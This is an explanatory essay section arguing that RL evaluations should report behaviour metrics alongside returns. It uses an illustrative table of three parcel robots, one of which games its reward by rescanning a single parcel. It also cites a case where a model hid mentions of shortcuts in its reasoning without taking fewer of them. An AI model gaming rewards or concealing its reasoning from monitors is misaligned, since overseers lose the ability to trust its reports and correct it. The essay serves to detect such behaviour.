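The three parcel robots with equal average returns show how these methods fit together. Every number in this sample is illustrative.

- Purpose: deliver as many parcels as possible without falling down the stairs.
- Reward: 1 point per scan and −40 for a fall. Nothing in the reward depends on delivery.
- Oversight metrics, chosen before testing and kept out of the reward: deliveries, falls and repeated scans. A repeated scan is any scan of a parcel that the robot has already scanned in the same episode.
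- Test: 1,000 rollouts of one trained policy per robot. The results describe these three policies, not the algorithms that trained them.
- Known failure: a robot can earn points by scanning one parcel again and again.
- Review: repeat the test after any change to the reward, the scanner or the building.

| Illustrative result | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10 | 10 | 10 |
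| Standard deviation of returns | 0 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 5% of returns | 10 | −28 | 10 |
| Episodes with a fall | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Deliveries per episode | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Share of scans that are repeats | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The 95% interval is 9.5 to 10.5 for B's average return and about 4% to 6.5% for its fall rate. A and C never fell in 1,000 episodes, so their true fall rates are probably below 0.3%.

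The report also shows how C's behaviour developed:

| Illustrative result for robot C | 25% of training | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Deliveries per episode | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of scans that are repeats | 0% | 0% | 63% | 90% |

The learning curve rises throughout, but deliveries peak halfway through training. A designer who plotted both would probably stop there and correct the reward.

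The videos show the rollouts at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of return, the rollout with the lowest return, and three random ones. B falls just often enough for its 5th-percentile rollout to show a fall. If it fell in only 4% of rollouts, that video would show an ordinary delivery round, but the lowest-return video would still show a fall. C's returns are all equal, so ranking them is useless, but any clip of C shows it scanning the same parcel.

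### Objections to reporting behaviour

Researchers who choose a measure after seeing the results can pick one that makes a favoured algorithm look good or a rival look bad. Even if two algorithms behave alike, comparing them on 20 independent measures gives a 64% chance of at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level. Late choices are sometimes necessary, because people often discover strange behaviour only by watching the agent. Researchers can then define the measure on one set of runs and test it on new seeds. They should also report how many measures they tried.

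Nobody can list every behaviour in advance, and no reporting practice fully solves this problem. Randomly chosen rollouts may show unexpected behaviour. Publishing the recordings lets other people apply measures the original team did not consider, as happened with the SWE-bench logs. Recordings from the original task would still not have revealed the CoinRun agent's mistaken goal, which appeared only after researchers moved the coin.

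The work needed to describe behaviour depends on the method. If a run takes 10 million steps, playing 20 test episodes of 1,000 steps at each of 20 checkpoints adds 400,000 steps, or 4%. Many researchers already play such episodes to draw the learning curve, and can count deliveries or collisions in them with little extra computation. Human attention is more limited than computation, which is a reason to show seven well-chosen rollouts rather than 700.

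Like any other proxy, a behaviour measure can also become a target. When Google accidentally penalised signs of shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts less but did not take fewer of them. Keeping oversight metrics out of the reward, as Gilbert and colleagues recommend, removes the most direct pressure to game them, but some remains if designers train 20 versions and keep the one with the best score. If they had counted a repeat only when a robot scanned the same parcel twice in a row, a robot that alternated between two parcels would have scored zero repeats and could easily have been chosen. Designers can reduce this risk by holding back at least one measure until they have chosen the final version.

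The last objection is that looking inside the network teaches more than watching the agent, but an account of the internals also needs to be checked against behaviour. The internals might show what an agent would do in situations that nobody tested, which would be a great advantage for agents that behave identically on every available test. In Pong, however, maps of the network's attention looked reassuring, and researchers found that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle only by holding that paddle still. In ForageWorld, the recordings of the recurrent layer were informative largely because the researchers could relate them to the paths and choices they had already measured. The influence scores that Rachum and colleagues propose also start from a behaviour measure, since researchers must first choose which behaviour to trace.
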